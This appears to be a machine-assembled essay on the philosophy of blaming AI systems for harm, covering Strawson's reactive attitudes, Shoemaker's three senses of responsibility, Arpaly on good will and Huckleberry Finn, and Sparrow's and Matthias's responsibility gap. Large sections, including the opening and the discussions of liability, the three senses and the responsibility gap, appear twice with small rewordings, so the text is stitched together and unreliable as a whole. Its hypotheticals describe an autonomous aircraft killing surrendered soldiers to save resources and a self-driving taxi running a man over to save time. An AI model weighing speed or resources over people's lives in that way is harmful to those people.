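# Good will and the blameworthiness of AI systems that cause harm

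## What it means to hold an AI system responsible for harm

Philosophers of moral responsibility study when it is right to praise or blame someone for what they have done. They have nearly always focused on adult humans, discussing toddlers and animals mainly as examples of creatures that nobody can properly blame. Over the past two decades, some of these philosophers have asked whether an AI system, such as a self-driving car, a hospital robot or an autonomous weapon, can itself be to blame for causing unjustified harm.

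Much of the argument depends on good will, meaning concern for what matters morally, such as other people's lives and interests. We tend to blame a person who hurts us out of malice or indifference to our safety, and to excuse a person who hurts us by accident. Some philosophers now argue that certain AI systems can lack good will in the sense that makes people blameworthy. Others think that describing AI systems this way is only a metaphor.

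### Cause, liability and blame

The word "responsible" covers several relations between an agent and a harm. The simplest is causation. When people say a storm was responsible for a power cut, they mean only that the storm caused it. People can also cause harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that a young child can do so. So can an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect, since it is hard to see what she did wrong.

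Few would dispute that machines can be responsible in this causal sense. In *Killer Robots*, a much-cited paper on autonomous weapons, Sparrow (2007) grants that we can easily imagine a robot, or any machine, causing a death. We are reluctant to accept the further idea that the robot is morally responsible for it.

Legal liability concerns what a court may make someone pay or undergo, and its conditions need not match those of moral blame. Under strict liability, a firm may have to compensate an injured customer even though it took every reasonable precaution. Liability rules also vary from country to country, and the moral question stays open wherever the law has no answer. So a judgment against a manufacturer does not settle whether anyone behaved badly, and making AI systems legally liable would not by itself make them blameworthy.

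### Three senses of moral responsibility

Moral responsibility may come in more than one kind. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare two cases in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. In the first, Abegail steps on your foot because someone pushed her, and in the second, Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts equally in both cases, but you will probably respond very differently once you learn why each of them did it.

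One difference is that Babila's step shows that she is cruel, or at least acted cruelly, so it makes sense to disapprove, whereas Abegail's shows nothing of moral interest about her. An agent is responsible in the sense philosophers call *attributability* when her conduct warrants a moral evaluation of her, for example as cruel or ruthless. Blame of this kind can be quite unemotional. In an example adapted by Altehenger and colleagues, two people discuss a coming strike in France. One faults the lorry drivers for their greed and the other faults the management for its stinginess, but neither needs to be angry.

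You might also ask both women why they did it. Abegail can explain that someone pushed her, but she has no decision to defend. Babila had a reason, and you can ask her to justify acting on it. This is *answerability*, the sense of responsibility in which others can rightly ask an agent to explain and justify what she did.

Finally, you may resent Babila, and if she had broken your foot, you might think she deserved a penalty. *Accountability* is the sense of responsibility in which resentment, sanctions or punishment can be fitting or deserved. Resentment is what Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, named a reactive attitude. Reactive attitudes, which also include indignation and gratitude, are responses to the will that others show towards people.

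The example as told does not separate the three senses of responsibility, because Babila is responsible in all of them and Abegail in none. But suppose Babila grew up in such squalid circumstances that she had almost no chance to learn respect for other people. Her step would still be cruel, though it would be much less clear whether punishing her for it was fair. The philosopher Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in 1996 partly for this kind of reason. One can also think Babila cruel while doubting that anybody ever deserves punishment, or while thinking that she has something more urgent to do than explain herself to you.

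The threefold division comes from David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). According to the review of *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in the later version of the theory attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability her judgment and accountability her regard for others. An agent may therefore be responsible in one sense but not in another, which will appeal to anyone looking for a modest kind of responsibility that machines could have.

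Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, rejects this division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. If you called Joe a disloyal friend because he never visited Bill in hospital, and then learned that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, you would probably take the remark back. The disorder explains a great deal about how Joe behaves, but he is not answerable for it. Smith infers that even calling someone disloyal presupposes that the person could be asked to justify himself.

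Smith argues against treating accountability as a separate category, using Shoemaker's story of George, who gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers on every anniversary. In the original, she is quietly disappointed. If she lost her temper instead, George would have done exactly the same thing, so it would be odd if he were now responsible in a new sense. This seems right as an objection to letting Martha's actual reaction decide what kind of responsibility George bears, but it is a weaker objection to a theory about which reactions would be *fitting*.

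On Smith's view, an agent is responsible only for what reflects its own evaluative judgments, meaning its assessments of what counts as a reason for what. A system that makes no such judgments is therefore not responsible in any moral sense and cannot be blamed even in a milder way. Altehenger and colleagues instead assume that an agent can be responsible in one sense but not another. They claim only attributability for AI systems and do not claim that any machine deserves punishment.

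### Being blameworthy and being useful to blame

An agent is blameworthy when she is a fitting target of blame, whether or not blaming her would do any good. People easily confuse whether blame is fitting with whether it is useful, and some philosophers have deliberately treated these as the same question. In 1930, Moritz Schlick argued that asking who is responsible means asking where punishment or reward should be applied to be effective.

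Blaming someone can have good effects even when that person has done nothing wrong. Suppose that loudly scolding Abegail would make everyone else on a crowded train hold on more tightly. The scolding might prevent several bruised feet, but Abegail would have done nothing to deserve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories like Schlick's have drawn particularly strong criticism because good consequences might favour treating someone known to be innocent as guilty.

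Altehenger and colleagues compare misplaced blame to amusement at a joke that is not funny. Someone may have an excellent reason to laugh, if the boss told it, for example, but the amusement does not fit the joke. Similarly, blame can be justified overall, because the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, and still not fit its target, because the target is not blameworthy.

Blaming a machine may have useful effects, but those effects cannot show that the machine is to blame. This is especially easy to overlook with AI systems, because correcting them so often works. Engineers train many systems by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and on a literal reading of Schlick's test, that alone might make such a system responsible. But nobody who marks a message as misfiled thinks the spam filter deserved the correction.

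### The responsibility gap

One practical reason philosophers asked whether a machine could be responsible for harm was that the people around it had begun to look like poor candidates. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies how the device will behave, and the operator takes responsibility by using it on those terms. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division is based on control, because we hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and direct.

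Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts its own program to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its settings since it left the factory. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer could not prevent them all without removing the system's ability to learn.

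In another of Matthias's cases, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then collides with a small child. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

Sparrow takes a more serious case and considers whether the machine itself could be responsible too. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has identified the soldiers correctly. It kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, we would charge the pilot with a war crime.

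The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. Even if they didn't, blaming them for the choices of a weapon that has learned from experience would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Sparrow thinks that the more truly the weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commanding officer responsible, though the officer seems easier to blame than the programmers. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but shells do not select their targets.

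The last candidate is the aircraft itself. Sparrow rejects it because moral responsibility, as he understands it, implies that punishment could be appropriate, and punishment requires a target that can suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy. Dismantling the aircraft would not punish it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame. Since he also holds that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

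His argument against holding the machine responsible concerns accountability and leaves attributability largely untouched. Perhaps one could call the aircraft ruthless without supposing that it can suffer. Whether that would close the responsibility gap depends on what kind of responsibility one thought was missing. It would not help a bereaved relative who wants somebody punished. Altehenger and colleagues concede that their proposal can help only if the gap concerns moral responsibility in some sense other than liability to punishment or a duty to explain.

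Philosophers also disagree about the gap itself. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) identifies three main responses. Some philosophers argue that human designers or users meet the usual conditions for responsibility after all. Others say that these cases are accidents, for which nobody has to be responsible. A third group revises the conditions. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) proposes an especially bold revision by looking for ways to hold the machine responsible.

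One worry about blaming machines is that it would give their makers a scapegoat. Sparrow does say that when an agent acts autonomously, we cannot hold anyone else responsible for its actions. I find that hard to reconcile with ordinary cases.

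## What it means to hold an AI system responsible for harm

Philosophers of moral responsibility study when it is right to praise or blame someone for what they have done. They have nearly always focused on adult humans, using toddlers and animals mainly as examples of creatures that nobody can properly blame. Over the past two decades, some of these philosophers have asked whether an AI system, such as a self-driving car, a hospital robot or an autonomous weapon, can itself be to blame when it causes unjustified harm.

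Much of the argument is about good will, which here means concern for what matters morally, such as other people's lives and interests. We tend to blame people who hurt us out of malice or indifference to our safety, and to excuse those who hurt us by accident. Some philosophers now argue that certain AI systems can lack good will in the same sense that makes people blameworthy, while others think such talk is only a metaphor.

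### Cause, liability and blame

The word "responsible" covers several relations between an agent and a harm. The least demanding is causation, as when a storm is responsible for a power cut. People too can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that a young child can do so. So can an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect, since it is hard to see what she did wrong.

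Few people dispute that machines can be responsible in this causal sense. In *Killer Robots*, a paper on autonomous weapons, Sparrow (2007) grants that we can easily imagine a robot, or any other machine, causing a death. But we balk at the idea that the robot is morally responsible for it.

Legal liability concerns what a court may make someone pay or undergo, and its conditions need not match those of moral blame. Under strict liability, a firm may have to compensate an injured customer even if it took every reasonable precaution. Liability rules also vary from country to country, and the moral question remains open where the law has no answer. So a judgment against a manufacturer does not settle whether anyone behaved badly, and making AI systems legally liable would not by itself make them blameworthy.

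### Three senses of moral responsibility

Moral responsibility may come in more than one kind. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare two cases. Abegail steps on your foot because someone pushed her, while Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts equally in both cases, but you will probably respond very differently once you learn why each of them did it.

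One difference between the two women is that Babila's step shows cruelty, so it makes sense to disapprove, while Abegail's shows nothing of moral interest about her. Philosophers call this sense of responsibility *attributability*. An agent is responsible in this sense when her conduct warrants a moral evaluation of her, for example as cruel or ruthless. Blame of this kind doesn't require anger. In an example Altehenger and colleagues adapt, about a coming strike in France, one person calmly faults the lorry drivers for their greed and another just as calmly faults the management for its stinginess.

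You might also ask both women why they did it. Abegail can explain that someone pushed her, but she has no decision to defend. Babila had a reason, and you can ask her to justify acting on it. An agent is responsible in this sense, called *answerability*, when others can rightly ask her to explain and justify what she did.

You may well resent Babila, too, and if she had broken your foot, you might think she deserved a penalty. *Accountability* is the sense of responsibility in which resentment, sanctions or punishment can be fitting or deserved. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, called resentment a reactive attitude. Reactive attitudes, which also include indignation and gratitude, are responses to the will that others show towards people.

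Babila is responsible in all three senses and Abegail in none, so this form of the example does not show how the senses differ. But suppose Babila grew up in such squalid circumstances that she had almost no chance to learn respect for other people. Her step is still cruel, though it is much less clear whether it is fair to punish her for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction between attributability and accountability to a 1996 paper by Gary Watson that raised this sort of worry about fairness. One can also think Babila is cruel while doubting that anybody ever deserves punishment, or while thinking that she has something more urgent to do than explain herself to you.

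The threefold division comes from Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). According to the review of *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the later version of the theory ties attributability to an agent's character, answerability to her judgment and accountability to her regard for others. An agent may therefore be responsible in one sense but not in another, which will appeal to anyone who hopes to find some modest kind of responsibility for machines.

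Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply under the same main title, rejects the division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. If you called Joe a disloyal friend because he never visited Bill in hospital, and then learned that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, you would probably take the remark back. The disorder explains a great deal about how Joe behaves, but he is not answerable for it. Smith infers that even a judgment like "disloyal" presupposes that one could ask the person to justify himself.

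Smith argues against a separate category of accountability using a story about George, who gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers on every anniversary. In the original version, she is quietly disappointed. If she lost her temper instead, George would have done exactly the same thing, so it would be odd if he were now responsible in a new sense. This seems right as an objection to letting Martha's actual reaction decide what kind of responsibility George bears, but it is a weaker objection to a theory about which reactions would be *fitting*.

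Smith holds that an agent is responsible only for what reflects its own evaluative judgments, meaning its assessments of what counts as a reason for what. If so, a system that makes no such judgments is not responsible in any moral sense, and not even a milder form of blame applies to it. Altehenger and colleagues assume that an agent can be responsible in one sense but not another. They claim only attributability for AI systems, not that any machine deserves punishment.

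### Being blameworthy and being useful to blame

An agent is blameworthy when she is a fitting target of blame, whether or not blaming her would do any good. Fittingness and usefulness are easy to confuse, and some philosophers have deliberately equated them. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where to apply punishment or reward so that it works.

Blaming someone can have good effects even when that person doesn't deserve it. Suppose that loudly scolding Abegail would make everyone else on a crowded train hold on more tightly. The scolding might prevent several bruised feet, but Abegail would have done nothing to earn it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories of this type have drawn particularly strong criticism because they could favour treating someone known to be innocent as guilty.

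Altehenger and colleagues compare misplaced blame to amusement at a joke that is not funny. Someone may have excellent reasons to laugh, such as the boss having told the joke, but the amusement does not fit the joke. Similarly, even when the reasons for blaming someone outweigh the reasons against, the blame can still be wrong in one respect because its target is not blameworthy.

Blaming an AI system may have useful effects, but those effects cannot show that the system is to blame. It is especially tempting to confuse the usefulness of blame with blameworthiness here, because correcting AI systems so often works. Engineers train many systems by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and on a literal reading of Schlick's test that alone might make such a system responsible. But nobody who corrects a spam filter for misfiling a message thinks the filter deserved the correction.

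### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had a practical reason to consider holding the machine itself responsible, because the people around it had begun to look like poor candidates. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies how the device will behave, and the operator takes responsibility by using it on those terms. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division is based on control, since we hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and direct.

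Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts its own program to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its settings since it went into service. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and the manufacturer could not remove them all without removing its ability to learn.

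In another of Matthias's cases, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

Sparrow considers a more serious case and includes the machine among the candidates for responsibility. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft is working properly and has identified the soldiers correctly. It kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, we would call it a war crime.

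The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, blaming them for the choices of a weapon that has learned from experience would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow thinks that the more truly the weapon chooses its own, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible.

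Sparrow also rejects the last candidate, the aircraft itself, because moral responsibility, as he understands it, implies that punishment could be appropriate, and punishment requires a target that can suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy. Dismantling the aircraft would not punish it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear the blame themselves. Since he also holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

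His case against the machine concerns accountability and leaves attributability largely untouched. Perhaps one could call the aircraft ruthless without supposing that it can suffer. Whether that would close the gap depends on what one thinks is missing. Calling the aircraft ruthless offers nothing to a bereaved relative who wants somebody punished, and Altehenger and colleagues concede that their proposal cannot help if the debate is about whom to punish or who has to provide an explanation.

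Philosophers also disagree about the responsibility gap itself. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) describes three main responses to it. Some philosophers argue that the usual conditions for responsibility are met after all. Others say that these cases are accidents, for which nobody has to be responsible. Still others would revise the conditions so that someone meets them. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) examines how we might hold AI systems themselves responsible.

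One worry about that last move is that it would give the makers a convenient scapegoat. Sparrow says that where an agent acts autonomously, we cannot hold anyone else responsible for its actions. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary cases. If a friend dared Babila to stamp on your foot, the friend would be to blame for the dare, but that wouldn't make Babila any less to blame for stamping. Altehenger and colleagues leave room for blaming designers and users alongside the system. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer who cannot be held responsible for what an elevator did on a given day may still be responsible for having sold it without a proper warning.

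### Two questions about good will

To lack good will is to have little or no concern for what matters morally. This indifference differs from the ill will of Babila, who wants to hurt you.

If responsibility for harm requires a lack of good will, then whoever is responsible for a harm must have cared too little about something that mattered.

Altehenger and colleagues say that a lack of good will is sufficient for responsibility, at least for attributability, and that an AI system can have this lack. Their main example is a self-driving taxi that runs a man over to save time. The mere absence of good will is not enough, since a collapsing bridge has no concern for the people on it and nobody blames the bridge. The serious claim is that an agent is blameworthy when its conduct *expresses* a lack of good will.

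The two questions can have different answers because a sufficient condition need not be a necessary one. Drowning is enough to kill a person, but most people die of something else. Likewise, indifference might be enough to make an agent blameworthy even if agents can also be responsible for harm without it. Babila could be an example of responsibility without indifference if she cares about other people as much as anyone should but wanted to hurt you on this one occasion.

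The answers may also vary with the sense of responsibility. An agent's indifference might be enough to call it ruthless but not enough to justify punishing it, if punishment also requires a fair chance to have become better or a capacity to suffer. A theory of blame can't settle whether a machine can be indifferent in the relevant way without an account of what goes on in machines. A philosopher could consistently hold that indifference is enough for blame and that no machine is capable of it.

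## Good will, ill will and indifference

Philosophers who tie blame to good will mostly trace the idea to "Freedom and Resentment", a lecture Strawson gave to the British Academy in May 1962. It addressed an old dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including what people choose. Pessimists, as Strawson called them, thought that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true. Optimists, such as Schlick, thought that blame and punishment would still make people behave better, and that this was reason enough to keep them.

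Strawson thought both sides had overlooked the ordinary fact that we care a lot about what other people's actions show about their attitude to us. In his example, someone treads on your hand, either by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt. This makes the same point about resentment as the story of Abegail and Babila. Similarly, you feel gratitude towards someone who meant to do you good, but not towards someone whose plans happened to benefit you. Sometimes the attitude is the whole injury, as with a deliberate snub.

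Strawson thought these reactions reflect a demand that other people show us some good will, or at least not malice or indifferent disregard. What we expect of someone depends on whether they are a friend, a colleague or a stranger. We make the same demand on behalf of others, which is why we feel indignant when someone mistreats a third person, and we make it of ourselves, which is why we feel guilt. For Strawson, making the demand simply consists in being prone to such feelings.

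### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson divided the reasons for not resenting an injury into two groups, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions. "He didn't mean to", "he hadn't realised" and "they left him no alternative" are excuses. If you accept an excuse, you still demand good will from the person, and you conclude that he met the demand this time. A driver who brakes too late because a parked van hid a child may care about children as much as anyone does.

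"He's only a child" is an exemption. A toddler who bites his sister may want to hurt her, but we don't expect from him the kind of regard that we expect from adults. Strawson also counted severe mental illness and the complete lack of a moral sense as grounds for exemption. An excuse concerns the will behind a particular act, whereas an exemption concerns whether we can demand good will from the agent at all.

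The distinction is awkward to apply to machines. Suppose a delivery robot knocks a woman over because mud has covered its camera. The mud would excuse the robot only if we could have demanded good will from it to begin with. We don't excuse a toaster, for example, because we can't demand good will from it.

We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards those we exempt, seeing them as people to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. We can fight or negotiate with someone we see in this way, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them. Strawson noticed that we can also take this attitude towards normal adults for a while, to escape the strain of dealing with them or out of curiosity. The boundary is also not sharp, since parents treat a growing child partly as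 someone to train and partly as someone who can already let them down.

### Why determinism does not settle who is to blame

Strawson used the distinction between excuses and exemptions to argue that determinism is irrelevant to blame. Determinism could undermine blame in general only by giving everyone an excuse or exempting everyone. But determinism doesn't imply that everyone who causes an injury was ignorant of what they were doing or had an acceptable reason for it. Strawson remarked that if this were true, universal good will would reign.

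Strawson's text suggests a reply to the pessimist who objects that determinism gives everyone an excuse, since nobody could have helped what he did. Strawson counted "he couldn't help it" as an excuse when some further fact supports it, such as that someone pushed the man. The push shows that the injury did not come from malice or indifference. The fact that Babila's wish to hurt you had causes doesn't show this, because it was still a wish to hurt you.

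He also rejected universal exemption, arguing that not everyone can be abnormal and that when we do exempt people, it isn't because we think causes fixed their behaviour. He said it would be grotesque to think of a growing child as emerging patchily from a state in which its behaviour is determined into one in which it isn't.

Strawson found it practically inconceivable that a general belief in determinism could persuade us to take the objective attitude to everybody, all the time, because that would end human relationships as we know them. On whether it would nevertheless be rational to do so, he answered that our proneness to reactive attitudes is part of the framework of human life and does not come up for review as a whole. He added that if we could choose, we would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would not affect the answer.

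Interpreters disagree about how this last step works. According to Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, many take Strawson to be saying that people are psychologically incapable of giving up the reactive attitudes altogether. Others take him to be making a more conceptual point, that nobody can support or challenge a whole practice using notions that the practice itself creates. Hieronymi thinks neither reading would lead someone to expect what Strawson actually wrote. The psychological reading makes his argument weak, since people may be unable to stop doing something they have no good reason to do.

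It would also be of little use to someone who wants to blame machines, since we could all stop resenting software without becoming lonelier. Strawson's account of excuses applies better to machines. If an excuse has to show something about the agent's will, then the fact that an AI system's code and training caused its behaviour does not excuse it, just as the fact that Babila's brain obeys the laws of physics does not excuse her. The system might still be exempt. Strawson allowed that unusually unfortunate formative circumstances can push us towards the objective attitude, and someone might think that being designed by a company is such a circumstance.

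### Huckleberry Finn and the meaning of good will

Strawson wrote of good will, regard, affection and esteem without defining any of them. Later philosophers have offered competing accounts of good will, which they often test on Mark Twain's character Huckleberry Finn.

Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the river on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him amounts to stealing. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets a perfect opportunity, he finds that he can't, so he does the right thing while convinced that it is wrong. *Being true to your true self* (Oxford University Press, 2015) recounts the scene in which he declares, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell".

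Whether Huck deserves praise depends on what moved him. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett saw him as merely soft-hearted, a boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), prefers a reading on which Huck has gradually come to see Jim as a person like himself. Jim talks the way Huck does and shares his superstitions, and Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which would make no sense if he thought Jim less than human. On this reading, Arpaly thinks, Huck is a good boy, though bad at moral theory. He never concludes that slavery is wrong, but he is reluctant to betray Jim largely because Jim is a person, which is what makes betraying him wrong.

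She therefore takes good will to be concern for what is in fact morally relevant, whether or not the agent thinks of it as moral. Her example of Ron, an imaginary extremist, shows the problem with relying on the agent's own opinion. Ron would love to kill Tamara, who is Jewish. He refrains because he wants to do what is right and believes that killing Jews is wrong, although he doesn't think killing people is wrong in general. He does the right thing from a sense of duty, but he gives no weight to Tamara's life as such.

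Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) develops this account more fully. To have good will is to desire the right or the good intrinsically, that is, for its own sake, and to think of it in the right way. Huck might have an intrinsic desire that everyone be treated with respect. He may also want people to respect Miss Watson's property, but he doesn't act on that desire. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the details of his motive matter a good deal. If Huck simply wanted never to hand a friend over to the authorities, he would have protected even a friend who was planning something dreadful, and his loyalty to Jim would earn him no praise.

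The reviewer's main objection concerns addiction. If badness consists in wanting other things much more than one wants to do right, addicts should be among the worst people. Yet we think somewhat less badly of a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine than of one who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that habit drives much of what addicts do, and that addicts' cravings are out of proportion to their actual desires. The reviewer is unconvinced and remarks that habit doesn't make cruelty more excusable. The objection seems to show at least that we can't judge the strength of someone's concern simply by what they end up doing.

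Other philosophers agree that Huck's concern for Jim is what counts, but think caring involves more than desire. David Shoemaker identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions, so if Huck cares about Jim, he will be afraid when the slave-catchers come near and relieved when they leave. According to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Chandra Sripada thinks caring involves a wider set of dispositions, which concern motives, commitments and evaluations as well as feelings. A mother who cares about her son does things for him, would not want to stop caring, tends to see his happiness as valuable, and worries when he is late home.

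Sripada also counts Huck as praiseworthy, although Huck's judgment that helping Jim is wrong may seem to be a problem for Sripada's account. A person can tend to see something as valuable even when his upbringing keeps him from saying so, and Sripada allows that what people care about can conflict with their considered opinions.

Huck's case is harder to explain for philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert, who think the quality of a person's will lies in her judgments about what she has reason to do. Huck's considered judgment is that he should turn Jim in. If that judgment determined the quality of his will, his kindness in not turning Jim in would be a lapse and would show nothing good about him.

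A defender of the judgment view can answer that a judgment need not be conscious. When Huck apologises to Jim, he treats Jim's feelings as a reason to say sorry, and one might call that a judgment even though he would deny it. This is plausible, but it narrows the gap between the accounts, because a judgment that Huck would deny, and that shows only in how he treats Jim, is hard to tell apart from what Arpaly calls concern.

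Faraci and Shoemaker write in *Good Selves, True Selves* that, on Shoemaker's later theory, an action can express who someone is by coming from either his emotional dispositions or his evaluative commitments. When these conflict, as they do in Huck Finn, the person himself is divided.

Faraci and Shoemaker also asked members of the public about Tom, a character modelled on Huck. Tom is a racist who believes that he has a moral duty to humiliate non-white people, but he goes against his beliefs and helps a black man who has fallen. Some respondents read that Tom had grown up in an isolated place where people taught him racism. These respondents rated his praiseworthiness at 5.40 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Others read that he had learned to respect everyone and chosen racism as an adult, and their average rating was 4.28. When Tom spat on the man instead, the racist upbringing lowered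 his average blameworthiness rating from 6.68 to 5.4.

So people are quite willing to praise someone who acts against his own moral convictions, which is a problem for the view that good will is considered judgment. But surveys like this can't settle the dispute. The story leaves out why Tom helped, and respondents' own values may affect what they see in a person. In an earlier study that Faraci and Shoemaker describe, people read about Mark, an evangelical Christian who is attracted to men and believes that homosexuality is wrong. Fifty-seven per cent of liberals thought that only his attraction expressed his true self, compared with about 26 per cent of conservatives.

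### Three readings of "lack"

A falling stone, like the collapsing bridge, lacks good will on each of these accounts because it has no desires, feelings or judgments. We can call this mere absence.

Saying that an agent lacks good will is an accusation when the agent has motives but no moral ones. Arpaly mentions people who kill for profit. A contract killer need not hate his victim, and wanting money is not bad. But it is chilling that he gives the victim's life no weight against the money. If he had cared about the victim, that concern would have competed with his desire for money and might have stopped him. A stone also lacks good will, but saying so is not an accusation, because a stone has no desires for concern to compete with.

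It may still seem odd that an action could express a lack of concern. Sripada explains this by looking at the person's priorities. For example, a young father goes to a dance club on the evening of his daughter's birthday party. He goes because partying matters far more to him than she does, not because his lack of interest in her motivates him to go. Missing her party expresses that ranking.

Far more often, people have some concern for what matters morally but too little to change what they do. Arpaly's example is Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book. She knows her friend will be upset, and she feels guilty. But it is freezing outside and she wants to finish writing her novel, so she doesn't go to the post office. Arpaly distinguishes this from a failure to notice what matters, as with a mother who runs her adult son's life and can't grasp what "paternalism" means, however often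 someone explains it to her. In practice the two failings are hard to separate, as when a couple can't tell whether one of them doesn't see the dust or doesn't mind it, because people who don't care much about something also tend not to notice it.

If concern comes in degrees, so does blame. Arpaly's rule is that the more concern someone would have needed to act well, the less blameworthy she is for failing. It takes little concern to be kind on a good day and a lot to be kind while grieving, so unkindness on a good day shows more indifference. Arpaly applies the rule to people who did not hide Jews from the Nazis. Even if morality required them to hide Jews, doing so took such rare devotion that failing to do it hardly showed any indifference.

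An AI system could in principle lack good will in any of three ways. It might have no motives at all, like a stone. It might have goals that don't concern anyone's welfare. Or it might give some weight to people's safety, but more to speed. Someone could seriously propose to blame it only in the last two cases.

Having motives may not be enough to make an agent blameworthy, however. A cat playing with a wounded mouse plainly wants something and has no moral concern to restrain it, yet few people would think the cat blameworthy. Strawson would exempt the cat, and also a human being with no moral sense, because he thinks a complete lack of moral concern can exempt someone from blame. Some of the philosophers he inspired disagree. Altehenger and colleagues cite Talbert, Watson and Shoemaker, who hold that even psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. Anyone who blames the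 psychopath but not the cat would need to say what an agent must have besides motives, and an obvious candidate is an understanding of what one is doing to somebody.

### Indifference and malice

Arpaly separates ill will from indifference with a story in which Jeanne says something very rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If Jeanne comes from a place where people say "shut up" all the time and nobody minds, she has an excuse. If she has had a long day and wants to let off steam, and the fact that her words will hurt him doesn't stop her, she shows a lack of good will. Her desire to vent is harmless in itself, and she could usually satisfy it without hurting anyone. But if she enjoys making people suffer and wants Joseph to suffer, she shows ill will, because she is attracted to the very thing that makes the remark wrong.

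Arpaly thinks that, other things being equal, malice makes someone more blameworthy than indifference does. But an indifferent person can still be worse than a malicious one. Someone who will kill for money out of sheer indifference is far worse than a manager who mildly enjoys unnerving his staff.

Strawson held that indifference alone can warrant resentment. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, an agent is praiseworthy only if good will moves her to act, but moral indifference can make her blameworthy even without ill will. If their account applies to AI systems, we might be able to blame a system that has no moral concern for the harm it causes, even though we could never praise it for any good it does.

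### What a machine would need

Which of these accounts could apply to a machine depends on which mental capacities one thinks machines can have. If caring is a disposition to feel, a system without emotions cannot care about anyone, and its failure to care looks more like the stone's than the killer's. Sripada's account is at least as hard to satisfy, because it includes feelings along with several other things. On the judgment view, a machine would not need emotions, but it would have to judge that some considerations are reasons for acting and others are not.

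As Altehenger and colleagues report, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King argue that resentment can be a fitting response to an algorithm that shows too little care for a particular group of people. Babic and Johnson-King deny that decision-making algorithms make normative judgments in the usual sense, but hold that an algorithm can show too little care through its tendency to treat some things as having evaluative significance.

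A machine might also satisfy one account and fail another. In *Qualities of Will* (2013), Shoemaker makes a similar argument about people whose responsibility seems doubtful. He distinguishes three qualities of will, each of which requires different capacities and elicits different responses from us, so someone can be responsible in one way but not in another.

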